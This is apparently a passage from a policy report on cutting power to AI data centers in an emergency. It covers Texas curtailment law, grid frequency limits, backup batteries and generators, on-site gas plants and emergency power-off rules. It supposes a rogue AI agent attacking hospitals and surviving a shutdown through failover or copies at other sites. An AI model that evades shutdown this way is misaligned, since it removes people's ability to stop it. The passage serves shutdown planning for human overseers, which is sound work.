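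The law's section on mandatory curtailment has no 75-megawatt minimum, although Utility Dive described it as applying to sites of that size or larger. The law firm Butler Snow, in *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, reads the section as covering every noncritical customer at transmission voltage, which matches the text. A 40-megawatt site could therefore be covered.

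The connection date probably excludes more computing. OpenAI's campus in Abilene began operating in 2025, so at least part of it is probably exempt. ERCOT can still order the local utility to shed load, and the utility might choose to cut power to the campus. But the law did not require anyone to install equipment to do this before the site opened.

People also often misunderstand who would cut the power. Under mandatory curtailment, the enacted text gives that job to utilities under ERCOT's supervision. It does not contain the "ERCOT-controlled 'kill switch'" that the law firm Pillsbury (2025) described for data centers that share a site with a power plant. In load shedding, ERCOT normally tells each utility how many megawatts to cut, and the utility chooses the customers. An official who wanted to shut off one particular building would need a different kind of instruction.

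The backup order is a much weaker way to stop computing. ERCOT can issue it only after using nearly all the other help it can buy in the electricity market. The order directs a utility to make the customer either run its generators or reduce its demand, and a data center that chooses the generators can keep all its chips running.

During the debate over the bill, data center companies lobbied for 24 hours' notice before ERCOT could cut them off, but they got it only in the paid program. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that notice matters in that program because it relies on volunteers with sensitive equipment worth billions of dollars.

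### Data centers beside power plants

A data center next to a power plant can take electricity from it without using the wider grid. In Texas, a new large customer needs approval to share a plant's grid connection if the plant was already supplying the grid on its own by September 1, 2025. ERCOT, the grid operator, has 120 days to study the effects, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas then has 60 days to decide. If the commission misses its deadline, the arrangement goes ahead.

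The Public Utility Commission of Texas has since adopted *16 TAC §25.205* to carry out this part of the law. Its first case concerned an AI data center next to a wind farm. Commissioners approved the plan 5–0 in April 2026 and indicated that an emergency interruption could come with an hour's notice or less, according to E&E News' *Texas regulators let data center tap existing wind farm*. The final order in July was stricter and required the data center to be able to shed its full load within 30 minutes, by opening a breaker if necessary (Wilden, 2026, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*).

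The law firm White & Case points out that the obligation can exceed the wind farm's capacity. For example, a hypothetical 300-megawatt data center beside a 200-megawatt wind farm might have to shed all 300 megawatts. Thirty minutes is therefore the clearest official target in Texas for taking a whole data center off the grid, though it applies only to this site. Wilden notes that the order could become a template for others.

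The approval process exempts a plant that registered from the start as co-located with a data center, and a plant whose majority owner on January 1, 2025 was the data center's parent company. It also doesn't apply to a new plant that a developer builds for its own campus. Sites with no grid connection generally fall outside ERCOT's connection process, according to the American Public Power Association, and a utility has nothing to disconnect there.

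### The Texas rules in late 2026

By December 2026, Texas had adopted most of the rules that matter for disconnection, but it had paused new connections. In June, regulators approved a process called Batch Zero, in which ERCOT studies projects of at least 75 megawatts together. The process includes a route for customers that let ERCOT reduce their power use when local lines are overloaded. These customers must build the means to reduce demand on instruction, which could also help in other emergencies.

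In September, the commission adopted its standards for connecting large customers. DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, reports that the commission dropped a nonrefundable fee from its March draft and gave projects more time to start drawing power. The paid reduction program was on a slower schedule. In *SB 6 Implementation Shaping Data Center Future in Texas*, the law firm Perkins Coie expected work on the program to begin in January 2026 and the commission to adopt it later that year.

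Meanwhile, Abbott had ordered an audit of every data center waiting for a connection. In August, Patel (2026) reported in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* that projects could lose access to the grid if they failed to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community. Walton (2026) reported in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* that ERCOT aimed to finish by December. The pause also delays the sites that must have curtailment plans, so for now older sites make up a larger share of the computing in Texas.

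### PJM, the Southwest Power Pool and Great Britain

PJM covers many states, so no single state law could do there what Senate Bill 6 does in Texas. In October 2025, PJM was considering a policy of disconnecting large new data centers before ordering rolling blackouts, according to Energy Central's *PJM tries to ease threats to grid from supersize data centers*. Kavulla suggested that states in the region could offer faster connections to data centers that agree to reduce demand when asked.

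The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, has fast-track procedures for connecting very large customers. These mainly determine how quickly a data center gets power. In an emergency, the Southwest Power Pool relies on the same national standards as PJM and instructs utilities to shed load.

In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) found most grid operators' rules for connecting large customers insufficient and told them to write their own, more detailed rules, Utility Dive reported. The rules will probably differ by region, which would complicate an attempt to cut off one company's sites across the country.

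Great Britain has a single national operator and a more uniform procedure. Its Grid Code requires local network companies to be able to disconnect customers within 30 minutes of the operator's instruction. The companies also report each year how much demand they could cut within 5 minutes, 10 minutes, and so on in five-minute steps up to 30. Automatic equipment works much faster, and on August 9, 2019, it disconnected about 1.1 million customers within moments of a sudden loss of generation.

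The British procedure is also a way to protect the grid. The government classified data centers as critical national infrastructure in 2024, which may make officials more reluctant to cut off their power.

### Why these powers may not cover an AI emergency

Each emergency power in Senate Bill 6 depends on the condition of the grid. Mandatory curtailment applies "during firm load shed", and the backup order applies in an energy emergency. The Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill says the purpose is to protect households from outages by making large customers share the burden in a shortage. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) similarly says that Texas must manage growth in demand "to prevent reliability risks".

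Suppose an AI agent running in a Texas data center is hacking into hospitals on a mild April night, when the state has plenty of electricity. None of those conditions for cutting power would be met. A utility that disconnected the data center anyway would have to find another legal basis or risk a lawsuit from a customer that had paid its bills. The legal review might take longer than the disconnection itself.

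The case for cutting the supply would be stronger if the agent were attacking power plants or the grid's control systems. Grid operators could then reasonably treat the data center as a threat to reliability, though cutting its power might not stop the agent if it already had copies elsewhere. Whether governments have separate powers over AI systems is another legal question.

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the U.S. Energy Department order temporary changes in how companies generate and deliver power in an emergency. During a severe winter storm in January 2026, the department authorized the grid operators in Texas and the PJM region to call on backup generators at data centers. In early July, it told East Coast data centers to use their generators during a heatwave (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). The aim was to leave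 more grid power for air conditioning.

These measures moved data centers off the grid but did not shut them down. Still, the department can reach many data centers at once, and officials might use the same contacts to ask for a shutdown.

### Northern Virginia on July 22, 2026

Less than three weeks after the heatwave order, data centers in Northern Virginia disconnected from the grid without an order. According to Dominion's preliminary findings in Wharton's presentation, a conductor on a 230-kilovolt line pulled out of its metal sleeve at 7:56 a.m., apparently because badly tightened bolts had caused the sleeve to overheat. This caused a short circuit that made the voltage dip, and protective equipment disconnected the line.

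Faults on power lines are often brief, so equipment automatically reconnects a line to check whether the fault has cleared. This fault remained, and each attempt caused another voltage dip. In response, protective systems inside the data centers switched them to backup power. The first wave of transfers removed 2,970 megawatts of demand from the grid.

With so much less power flowing through the local lines, the voltage rose too high and set off a second wave of disconnections, totaling 1,099 megawatts. It came 67 seconds after the first, according to Dominion's timeline. Together, the two waves slightly exceed the overall loss of about 3,800 megawatts, perhaps because some sites had already begun to return. An early report, *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026), put the loss on the day lower, at more than 3,000 megawatts, or about 3 percent of PJM's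 demand.

PJM ordered power plants to reduce their output, and Dominion lowered the voltage. The imbalance between supply and demand returned to its permitted range within nine minutes, less than the 30 allowed. Customers saw lights flicker, but PJM reported no significant effect on reliability. The data centers were back on the grid within half an hour.

A similar event on July 10, 2024, was less than half as large. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, a lightning arrester failed on another 230-kilovolt line, and repeated attempts to reconnect the line produced six faults in 82 seconds.

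| | July 10, 2024 | July 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand lost | About 1,500 megawatts | About 3,800 megawatts |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 hertz | 60.092 hertz |
| Grid's recovery | Frequency normal after about 4 minutes | Imbalance within limits in 9 minutes |
| Data centers' return | About 1,260 megawatts stayed off for hours | Within 30 minutes |

The smaller event kept data centers off the grid for longer because some sites count voltage dips and, after several in quick succession, stay on backup power until staff reconnect them by hand. A utility therefore can't assume that a data center will reconnect as soon as its grid supply returns.

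The utility did not disconnect the data centers in either event. Dominion told McLaughlin that the data centers' own controls had moved them to backup power in 2026, and NERC found the same for the 2024 event. The events are good evidence of how the grid copes with a sudden large cut, but very weak evidence that such a cut would stop AI systems.

### Rules to keep data centers connected

Regulators have responded by trying to make data centers less likely to disconnect from the grid. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said that the data centers were too sensitive to voltage and were "disconnecting too early". Ride-through rules require large customers to stay connected through short disturbances like these.

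Texas regulators approved such rules in July 2026 (DiGangi 2026, *Texas PUC approves 'ride-through' rules for data centers*). An industry representative quoted in E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* estimated that compliance would cost $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt. At that rate, a 500-megawatt campus would pay $250 million to $500 million. Some companies also dispute ERCOT's authority to impose the rules, so the dispute could go to court.

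National rules are further behind. Six days before the Virginia event, FERC ordered NERC to submit its first standards for computing sites by December 31, 2026. These standards won't set minimum ride-through requirements, which PJM expects in 2027.

Ride-through rules limit how a data center's own equipment may react to a disturbance, so a utility can still open a breaker on purpose. If the rules work, they should make a large deliberate cut safer, because sites outside the target area would be less likely to disconnect too.

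### How far a cut moves the frequency

The US grid runs at 60 hertz, meaning that its alternating current completes 60 cycles a second. When demand suddenly falls, power plants briefly produce more than customers use, and the frequency rises. A simple formula gives the approximate change:

change in frequency = lost load ÷ frequency response

Frequency response is the number of megawatts it takes to move the grid's frequency by one hertz. Northern Virginia belongs to a grid that covers most of the eastern United States, so power plants across that area help absorb the change.

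The 2024 event gives a rough value for the response. If the frequency was exactly 60 hertz beforehand, 1,500 ÷ 0.047 is about 32,000 megawatts per hertz. For a loss of 3,800 megawatts, the formula then predicts:

3,800 ÷ 32,000 = 0.119 hertz

The frequency should have reached about 60.12 hertz in July 2026, but it peaked at 60.092, which implies a stronger response of about 41,000 megawatts per hertz. Some difference is expected because the response depends on which power plants are running. The starting frequency may also have differed, and in 2026 the load disconnected in two waves.

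For a larger deliberate cut, suppose a utility disconnected all the data centers in Northern Virginia's two main clusters. Dominion gives their maximum demand as 4,248 megawatts in Loudoun County and 2,186 in Prince William County, or 6,434 in total. Their peaks don't come at the same time, so this is an upper limit. Using both estimates of the response:

6,434 ÷ 41,000 = 0.16 hertz

6,434 ÷ 32,000 = 0.20 hertz

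The frequency would reach roughly 60.2 hertz. Power plants on the eastern grid can generally run continuously up to 60.5 hertz, so the rise alone shouldn't force them off. At the weaker frequency response, only a sudden loss of about 16,000 megawatts of demand would push the frequency to 60.5 hertz.

But the formula treats the whole eastern grid as one machine and leaves out local voltage and the limits of individual lines, which would probably cause trouble first. In July 2026, high voltage after the first wave set off the second. PJM's net exports to neighboring grids also jumped from about 2,100 to 5,300 megawatts in half a minute, as electricity that Virginia was no longer using flowed elsewhere.

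The Texas grid can tolerate less of a sudden cut. It is largely separate from other grids, and its peak demand of 86 gigawatts in 2024 was less than PJM alone was supplying on the morning of the Virginia event. The same cut would move the frequency four times as far on a grid with a quarter of the frequency response. One industry engineer warned E&E News about the danger of 2.6 gigawatts tripping at once in West Texas.

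### Why a staged cut is safer and slower

Grid operators handle large changes in demand every day, but usually over hours. The sensor company Ting, whose devices recorded the Virginia event, stresses that the speed of a drop in demand matters as well as its size. Disconnecting data centers in stages gives power plants time to reduce output and utilities time to correct the voltage before the next cut.

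If the utility cuts the 6,434 megawatts in steps of at most 1,500, about the size of the 2024 event, it needs five. If it waits ten minutes between steps, the last data centers lose grid power 40 minutes after the first. Each step should raise the frequency by less than 0.05 hertz, compared with up to 0.20 for a single cut.

The wait could be shorter if the grid operator knew about the plan in advance and had already reduced generation. Data center operators could also stop their computing before the utility opened the breakers, so that opening each one would disconnect much less load.

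In an AI emergency, cutting power in stages can let the AI keep running. The last sites on the list have grid power for 40 more minutes, which is ample time for failover to them unless the operator has already set the number of running copies to zero at every site.

A utility may not need stages to stop a single campus. Even the largest AI campuses draw roughly as much power as the load the eastern grid lost in July 2024, so a utility on that grid could probably cut one off in a single step if engineers had checked the effect on local voltage.

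## Batteries, generators and on-site power plants

When a utility cuts power to a data center, how long the computers keep running depends on the site's own power equipment. Some AI training halls would stop almost at once. Many cloud sites could continue for a day or more on diesel generators, and a campus with its own gas plant might lose little or no computing.

### The first minutes after a cut

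A server's own power supply can bridge only a very short gap. According to NERC's *Data Center Load Modeling Technical Reference* (2026), a draft guide for grid engineers, equipment built to the usual industry standard should survive 20 milliseconds of voltage below 70 percent of normal. The UPS has to take over within that time.

The most common type of UPS continuously converts grid power from alternating current to direct current and back, with a battery connected to the direct-current stage. If the grid fails, the battery supplies that stage and the servers continue to receive power without a break. Some operators save energy by letting grid power bypass the conversion, and the UPS can switch back to it in less than 2 milliseconds. Many hyperscalers put smaller batteries in or near the racks instead of using large central units.

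A diesel generator takes more than five seconds to start. NERC advises moving the load onto it gradually to limit wear, although some large generators can take their full load in one step. Ideally, the batteries last long enough for an orderly shutdown if the generators don't start.

*Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026) gives common battery runtimes of one to two minutes for hyperscale sites, five minutes for cloud and colocation sites, and 10 to 15 minutes for sites that serve financial companies. It also describes UPS support as lasting seconds to tens of seconds, so runtimes probably vary widely between sites.

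A brief dip in voltage doesn't have to start the generators. At the planned Walsh Data Center in Santa Clara, California, the UPS handles poor power quality and the generators run only when the supply is interrupted, according to the California Energy Commission. A site still on its batteries can return to the grid within seconds. Once it has switched to generators, it usually has to stay on them for 20 to 30 minutes, because running a diesel engine briefly or at low load can damage it.

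Sites also install more generators than they need. Walsh has 32 main generators of 3 megawatts each for a load of 80 megawatts, arranged so that four out of every five, or five out of every six, are enough. A larger project in San Jose has 36 generators of 3.25 megawatts each, but together they can't produce more than 99 megawatts, according to the California Energy Commission. Both sites have about a fifth more capacity than they can use, so shutting down a few generators wouldn't stop any computing.

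### Keeping the cooling on

In most data centers, the cooling equipment and the servers have separate electrical supplies. Owners provide backup power for the pumps and chillers they consider critical, but some other cooling equipment runs only on grid power. NERC notes that a data center can operate safely without its noncritical equipment for a certain period.

AI racks can probably run only briefly once cooling stops. Each rack in Microsoft's Fairwater design uses about 140 kilowatts, nearly all of which becomes heat, enough to warm a metric ton of water by 10 degrees Celsius in five minutes. If the pumps or chillers don't restart, the chips slow down and eventually shut down to avoid damage, even if they still have electricity.

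A grid cut could therefore make a site overheat and shut down even if the generators for its servers keep working. Owners provide backup for critical cooling to prevent this, so an official shouldn't count on overheating to stop a site.

### How long the batteries and fuel last

The battery time depends on how much energy the batteries store and how fast the site uses it:

battery time = stored energy ÷ load

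A 100-megawatt site with five minutes of battery time, the typical figure for a cloud site, stores about 8.3 megawatt-hours:

8.3 megawatt-hours ÷ 100 megawatts = 0.083 hours, or 5 minutes

The formula for generators is similar:

fuel time = tank volume ÷ burn rate

Specifications from the dealer CS Diesel Generators give a rough burn rate. A generator that appears from its model name to produce 800 kilowatts has a 2,100-gallon tank, which lasts 36 hours at full load. That is about 58 gallons an hour, or 73 gallons per megawatt-hour. A 400-kilowatt model from the same dealer burns about 70 gallons per megawatt-hour. At the higher rate, generators supplying a 100-megawatt site would burn about 7,300 gallons an hour.

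Walsh provides a realistic tank size. Its generators stand on two levels, and each one on the lower level has a 12,800-gallon tank, according to the California Energy Commission. If half the generators are on that level, their tanks hold 204,800 gallons, not counting any fuel stored on the upper level. Scaled up from 80 to 100 megawatts, that is 256,000 gallons:

256,000 gallons ÷ 7,300 gallons an hour = 35 hours

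Some sites store less. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, requires at least 12 hours of fuel at the capacity the site needs, according to Mission Critical. In this example, 12 hours would take about 88,000 gallons.

An operator can extend both times by stopping less important work:

| Load still running | Battery time | Fuel time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | 5 minutes | 35 hours |
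| 50 megawatts | 10 minutes | 70 hours |
| 10 megawatts | 50 minutes | About 15 days |

The real gains would be smaller than those in the table, which models the site as having one battery and one fuel tank. Each UPS supports its own part of the site, so turning off servers in one hall does not make the batteries in another last longer. Diesel engines also burn more fuel per megawatt-hour when they are lightly loaded.

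Ten megawatts could run almost 600 copies of a trillion-weight model, each on eight chips. A site that had stopped nine-tenths of its work could therefore keep a dangerous model running for days without a fuel delivery. To stop the model, staff would have to shut it down themselves or turn off the generators.

### Refueling

At full load, the example site uses about 175,000 gallons of fuel a day. A large tanker truck carries roughly 9,000 gallons, so the site would need about 20 deliveries a day. Operators often have contracts that promise them priority, but a supplier may have made the same promise to hospitals and other data centers in the area. Suppliers would struggle to keep up that rate of delivery for several large campuses at once.

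Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026) reported in April that conflict in the Middle East had raised diesel prices by up to 40 percent in the United States and up to 80 percent elsewhere. But cost alone is unlikely to stop an operator from running generators in an emergency. At an assumed price of $5 a gallon, the example site would spend about $875,000 a day on diesel, probably much less than its AI chips could earn.

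An official could ask fuel suppliers to stop deliveries. This would not affect computing until the tanks ran low, which is far too slow for an emergency stop, but it could limit how long an uncooperative site kept running.

The engines would probably outlast the fuel. The international standby rating limits a generator to 200 hours a year, or a little over eight days, according to the generator manufacturer Cummins. The rating is meant to guide buyers, and the engine does not shut off when it reaches the limit. Caterpillar's *Application of Cat® Generator Sets* (2013) explains that the Uptime Institute, for its two highest tiers, requires generators with no limit on consecutive hours at the load the site needs.

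### Training halls without backup

Batteries and generators are expensive, and a training run needs them less than a bank or a chatbot does because it can resume from its last checkpoint. Meier and colleagues write that AI training centers typically don't use UPS units for their computing equipment, because the batteries would cost more than the lost work is worth. The storage that holds the checkpoints does have UPS protection.

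According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), the company's Fairwater campus near Atlanta does without on-site generation, UPS systems and dual power paths for its GPUs because the local grid is reliable enough. Microsoft says the site can achieve 99.99 percent availability (about 53 minutes of downtime a year) at the usual cost of 99.9 percent (almost nine hours).

*An Atlanta computing hall built for an estimated 304,279 chips* (Rojas, 2026) describes a building with no diesel generators, fuel tanks or battery room. Microsoft's own description covers only the GPUs, so the storage, networking and management equipment may well have backup. Microsoft also mentions on-site energy storage, which smooths the swings in electricity use that large training jobs cause.

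Microsoft doesn't say how large that storage is. To supply Epoch AI's estimate of 636 megawatts for one minute, the storage would need to hold 10.6 megawatt-hours and release them within that minute. If Microsoft built it only to smooth fluctuations, cutting the grid supply would probably stop the GPUs within seconds.

Not all of Microsoft's new buildings work this way, so its sites may respond very differently to a grid cut. A permit document shows that Microsoft plans emergency generators for two buildings in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, but the project description doesn't make clear whether they will support AI chips or only other equipment.

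Training halls are the most likely to lack backup power, while sites that serve users usually have it. If officials cut the grid supply to all of a developer's campuses, they could stop its training runs in seconds but leave its finished models running for another day. That would help if the danger came from a model still in training, but much less if a finished model was already attacking hospitals.

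### Power plants behind the meter

A growing number of AI sites generate their own electricity all the time, not just during outages. In *Power First*, Vincent (2026) reports from an industry conference that this behind-the-meter generation is moving from backup to permanent infrastructure. The usual fuel is natural gas. Diesel generators are cheap to buy, but their fuel generally costs too much for continuous supply, according to the textbook chapter *Diesel Generators*.

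SpaceXAI has used gas turbines to power its Colossus campuses. Musk recently announced two more of the company's data centers in Southaven, Mississippi (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*).

The effect of a grid cut on a site with its own power plant depends on how much of the site's power comes from the grid. A hypothetical 500-megawatt campus might get 400 megawatts from its own turbines and 100 from the utility. If the utility opens its breaker, the plant has to separate from the grid and the campus has to shed 100 megawatts of computing load within seconds, perhaps with batteries covering the gap. The other 80 percent of the computing can continue for as long as gas keeps arriving.

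If the campus sheds the work too slowly, the overloaded turbines slow down and protective equipment may disconnect them. The campus would then depend on its batteries and any standby generators. A grid cut can therefore stop a site with its own plant, but only if the separation from the grid goes wrong. If spare turbines are already running, the campus may not have to shed any work.

The Information's *How Amazon Rewired Its Data Centers After Mississippi Power Warning* reports that the utility Entergy told Amazon earlier this year that it would have to start taking Amazon's Mississippi data centers off the grid at peak times. 东方财富网's Chinese summary of the story, *AI数据中心用电狂飙 美国密西西比州发出电力预警* (2026), says the warning led AWS to modify the automatic system that switches its data centers to backup sources such as gas generators.

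The change should help Entergy's other customers, because AWS can give up grid power when demand is high without stopping work. For the same reason, it makes Entergy's breakers less useful for halting AI.

Lutz (2026), in *Southern Co. contracted large load rises to 17 GW*, reports that the contract for OpenAI's planned 3.2-gigawatt data center near Savannah, Georgia, includes 1 gigawatt of "flexible demand response" to reduce peaks in demand. This is the first such provision the utility has written into a contract with a data center customer. OpenAI will get regular practice at stopping part of a campus if it pauses work to meet requests to cut demand, but the chips can keep running if it uses batteries or generators instead. Either way, more than two-thirds of the site's demand falls outside the provision.

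Wellinghoff, Baclig and Kaun warn that the growth of AI could also turn backup diesel generators into an everyday source of power (*The AI boom could shift diesel generators from backup to everyday use*, 2026). Their company, Inlyte Energy, develops batteries, so it would benefit if data centers chose an alternative to diesel. If they are right, more data centers will already be accustomed to running without the grid if anyone tries to shut them down by cutting off grid power.

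### What can stop an on-site plant

The operator of an on-site power plant can stop it fastest. Control room staff can normally shut down a gas turbine within minutes, and sooner in an emergency. But the operator may be a different company from the one that runs the servers, so an official may have to contact both.

The order also has to cover every source of power. If staff stop the turbines while the grid connection is live, the campus may draw more from the grid. If they stop the turbines and the utility opens its breaker, standby diesels may start. After the turbines, grid and diesels are all off, the batteries keep supplying the servers until they run down or someone disconnects them with switches inside the building.

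#### The gas supply

A gas plant usually stores little or no fuel on site, so its gas supplier can also shut it down by cutting off the gas. The security of the supply depends partly on the contract. A firm contract reserves pipeline capacity for the customer, while an interruptible one lets the pipeline company cut the customer off when capacity is short. *Entergy sees progress on Arkansas data center deal, strong Q3 sales* (Martucci, 2026) reports that Entergy has signed firm contracts for enough gas to supply 10 new power plants in Louisiana. Those plants will feed the grid, but a data center that depends on its own turbines has the same reason to want a firm contract.

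Some sites also use gas for backup power. The San Jose Data Center in California has gas-fired emergency generators with a capacity of up to 100 megawatts, according to the California Energy Commission. If a site like this lost both the grid and its gas supply, it would have only its batteries, unless it kept another fuel in reserve.

Stopping the gas supply would still be a clumsy way to halt AI. The pipeline company has its own control room, contracts and legal duties, and may never have considered such a request. It might need to send a crew, and closing a shared line could affect neighboring homes and businesses. If the power plant's operator is willing to help, calling the plant's control room would almost certainly be quicker.

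#### Permits

Large on-site plants generally need official approval. The California Energy Commission, for example, has exclusive authority to certify thermal power plants of 50 megawatts or more in the state, including the backup generators at a data center. An agency can attach conditions to a permit before a site opens, perhaps requiring an emergency contact or a shutdown procedure.

Permits are much less useful once an emergency has begun, because an operator can continue without one, at least until a regulator or court intervenes. Hale (2026), in *New Jersey hits data center with 'record' $1.1m fine*, reports that the state fined DataOne over 62 gas generators installed without permits in Vineland, which a drone had exposed. The fine is about $18,000 per generator, which may not deter a company spending billions of dollars on AI. The case also shows that an official who relies on permit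 records could cut off a site's known power sources and miss dozens of generators.

### What a grid cut does at different sites

These estimates assume that the equipment works and nobody inside the site stops the computing.

| Site design | Immediate effect on AI computing | How long computing can continue | What else would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hall with no backup for its chips | Stops | Milliseconds, or slightly longer if energy storage helps | Nothing, until grid power returns |
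| UPS but no generators | None | About 1 to 15 minutes | Disconnecting the batteries |
| UPS and diesel generators | None | Roughly 12 to 35 hours at full load, longer with less work or more fuel | Stopping the generators and disconnecting the batteries |
| UPS and gas backup generators | None | As long as gas arrives | Stopping the generators or their gas, then disconnecting the batteries |
| Gas plant that supplies part of the load | Some work may stop | The rest can run as long as gas arrives | Stopping the plant or its gas, and any backup |
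| Gas plant with no grid connection | None, because there is nothing to cut | As long as gas arrives | Stopping the plant or its gas, and any backup |

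## Switching off power inside the building

To stop the computers while batteries and generators are still running, someone has to disconnect the racks from those sources. An emergency power off (EPO) control, usually a large red button near an exit, does this for a whole computer room in one action. Many data centers don't have one, and operators of those that do often worry that someone will press it by mistake.

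### What the button disconnects

The button triggers a relay, which opens the switches or breakers that carry the computers' electricity. A simple circuit like this can work even if the cloud's control software, or control plane, has failed.

The control also cuts power to the room's dedicated cooling and air handling, and dampers in the ducts close to contain smoke. EC&M's *Protecting Information Technology Equipment and the NEC* explains that the lights can stay on.

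Lamendola points out in *National Electrical Code Top Ten Tips* that a UPS can keep the computers live after someone shuts off the building's main switch, so an EPO has to cut power from the UPS too. Otherwise, a firefighter spraying water into the room could hit live equipment.

The US fire standard for computer rooms applies its disconnection rule to any UPS inside the room, and the control must also disconnect the battery from the equipment it feeds. The text, reprinted by NFPA (2026), exempts power sources of 750 volt-amperes or less, roughly enough for one ordinary server.

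Large UPS units often stand in a separate room. The control then only has to cut the supply from the UPS to the computers, so the battery stays live after the racks lose power. In August 2025, Charles Macaulay of Microsoft proposed extending the UPS rule to units in separate rooms. Kelly Nicolello of the testing company UL Solutions asked the same committee to check whether existing rules cover the 800-volt direct-current systems now entering data centers.

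### The American rules

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes both of the main US documents. States and cities adopt its National Electrical Code into law, often with changes. Article 645 of the code covers computer rooms. It offers designers a trade, though people often read it as requiring an EPO button in every data center.

Many computer rooms have a raised floor, with cables and cooling air sharing the space underneath. A fire there can spread smoke quickly, so the code's ordinary wiring rules for such spaces are strict. Article 645 allows cheaper and more flexible wiring if the room meets six conditions, which NFPA (2024) sets out in its draft of the 2026 code:

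- a means of disconnecting the computers and the air handling
- separate air handling, or dampers that close in an emergency
- computer equipment that has passed recognized safety tests
- access only for people who maintain or operate the equipment
- fire-resistant walls, floors and ceilings
- no unrelated electrical equipment in the room

A designer who follows the ordinary wiring rules doesn't need Article 645 and can leave out the button. The 2026 code moves this provision but keeps the choice, according to *Understanding the 2026 NEC Changes to Article 645*, an industry forum post by jar546, a building official. The official admits wrongly enforcing the button requirement for years. Some designers objected, but none pointed out that their wiring made the button optional.

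Operators of new AI halls may have even less reason to accept the trade. Lee Kaiser of ORR Protection Systems, a fire protection company, told NFPA that the pipes for liquid-cooled servers more commonly run overhead than under the floor. If the power and data cables also run overhead, relaxed rules for underfloor wiring are of little use.

Even a room that uses the relaxed wiring can go without the button if it houses a "critical operations data system". EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained* quotes the definition, which covers systems that must run continuously for public safety, emergency management, national security or business continuity. Almost any commercial data center could claim business continuity, though the local authority has to agree.

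An exempt room must have smoke detection, fire suppression and suitable underfloor cables. Its operator must also maintain an approved procedure for cutting power and keep qualified people available at all times to advise emergency responders. In an AI emergency, the procedure and staff may be more useful than a button, because someone on duty should know how to cut the room's power.

The other document is NFPA 75, the fire standard for computer equipment, which not every jurisdiction adopts. NFPA created it after a 1959 fire at a Pentagon data center, which began when magnetic tape was too close to a lamp (IEEE's *Identifying and Eliminating Single Points of failure* (2017)). NFPA 75 requires a way to disconnect power regardless of the wiring the designer chooses, but it accepts a procedure and qualified staff in place of remote controls.

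NFPA 75 also requires that electronic equipment lose power automatically when a system floods the room with fire-suppressing gas, unless a risk assessment supports keeping the power on. If the power is to stay on, signs at the entrances must warn that the equipment will remain live.

Great Britain's wiring standard, BS 7671, has no equivalent of Article 645. It calls for emergency switching, operated by a single action, wherever someone may need to cut the supply to remove an unexpected danger. Designers therefore have to consider the dangers in the particular room, whereas in the United States they can avoid the button by choosing different wiring.

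### Why operators fear the button

Older US rules put the controls at the main exit doors, where people sometimes mistook them for door releases or pressed them as sabotage. TechTarget's *Data center EPO vulnerability fixed in 2011 National Electrical Code* describes how the industry spent years persuading NFPA to change the rule. Since 2011 the code has allowed the controls elsewhere, as long as authorized staff and emergency responders can reach them easily in a fire, but many older installations remain.

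An accidental press of an EPO button probably caused the failure of New York City's subway control center on August 29, 2021. NANOG's *Never push the Big Red Button (New York City subway failure)*, a discussion among network engineers, quotes the official investigation, which found that someone had most likely pressed the button by hand and that it had no protective cover. In the same discussion, Matthew Huff recalled a school visit to an insurance company's data center about 25 years earlier. An operator standing between the children and the mainframe to protect it leaned back and hit the EPO button.

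It is hard to say how common such accidents are. *Tips on Avoiding Emergency Power Off Disconnects in a Data Center* (2012) describes a survey of 453 people responsible for US data centers, 95 percent of whom had had an unplanned outage in the previous two years. Of those, 51 percent blamed at least one outage on "Accidental EPO/Human Error", a category too broad to show how many people pressed a button. It could also include mistakes that didn't involve the button, such as one described in the University of Illinois' *ECE 428 Lecture 27*. A contractor at hosting.com operated breakers in the wrong order, which shut down a UPS and took websites offline for one to five hours.

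The cost figures also cover outages of all kinds. BRG's *When Cyber Meets Concrete* cites a 2025 report in which more than half of respondents said their latest significant outage cost over $100,000, and 20 percent said over $1 million.

An accident in an AI hall could cost far more. Kaiser values the equipment in one AI rack at more than $8 million, and David Greenwald of Sandia National Laboratories told NFPA that downtime could cost several million dollars a day. An abrupt power loss can also damage equipment and data.

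Operators reduce the risk of accidental presses with covers, labels and alarms, all of which NFPA 75 permits. US government security guidance, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *PE-10 Emergency Shutoff*, calls for a way to cut power without approaching the dangerous equipment, and for protecting that control from accidental or unauthorized use. A clear cover serves both aims because it stops a stray elbow from hitting the button but delays a deliberate press by only about a second.

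### British Airways in 2017

In the best-known accidental power cut at a data center, British Airways lost power at Boadicea House, near Heathrow Airport, at about 9:30 a.m. on Saturday, May 27, 2017. The cut apparently didn't involve an emergency power-off (EPO) button. The data center was down for about 15 minutes, and the outage apparently also took down the airline's failover systems, according to The Register's *BA IT systems failure* (2017). Check-in, baggage handling, booking and the call centers all failed.

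British Airways said most of the damage came when the power returned. According to Fortune's *British Airways Says IT Collapse Came After Servers Were Hit* (2017), a surge overwhelmed the servers. Willie Walsh, chief executive of the airline's parent company, said an engineer had disconnected the power supply and then reconnected it (Computer Weekly's *British Airways IT glitch caused by human error, says IAG CEO*).

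British Airways canceled most flights from Heathrow and Gatwick for two days, affecting about 75,000 passengers. Computer Weekly later reported that the airline's parent company put the cost at around £58 million in compensation and lost business.

It is less clear who was to blame. The property company CBRE ran the data center for British Airways, and the two companies later settled. Head for Points' *British Airways settles with CBRE over May 2017 power outage* (2019) notes that nobody had publicly stated the exact cause. One expert in Computer Weekly's *The British Airways IT outage* argued that companies blame a technician or subcontractor when the real fault is in earlier management decisions about backup equipment and training.

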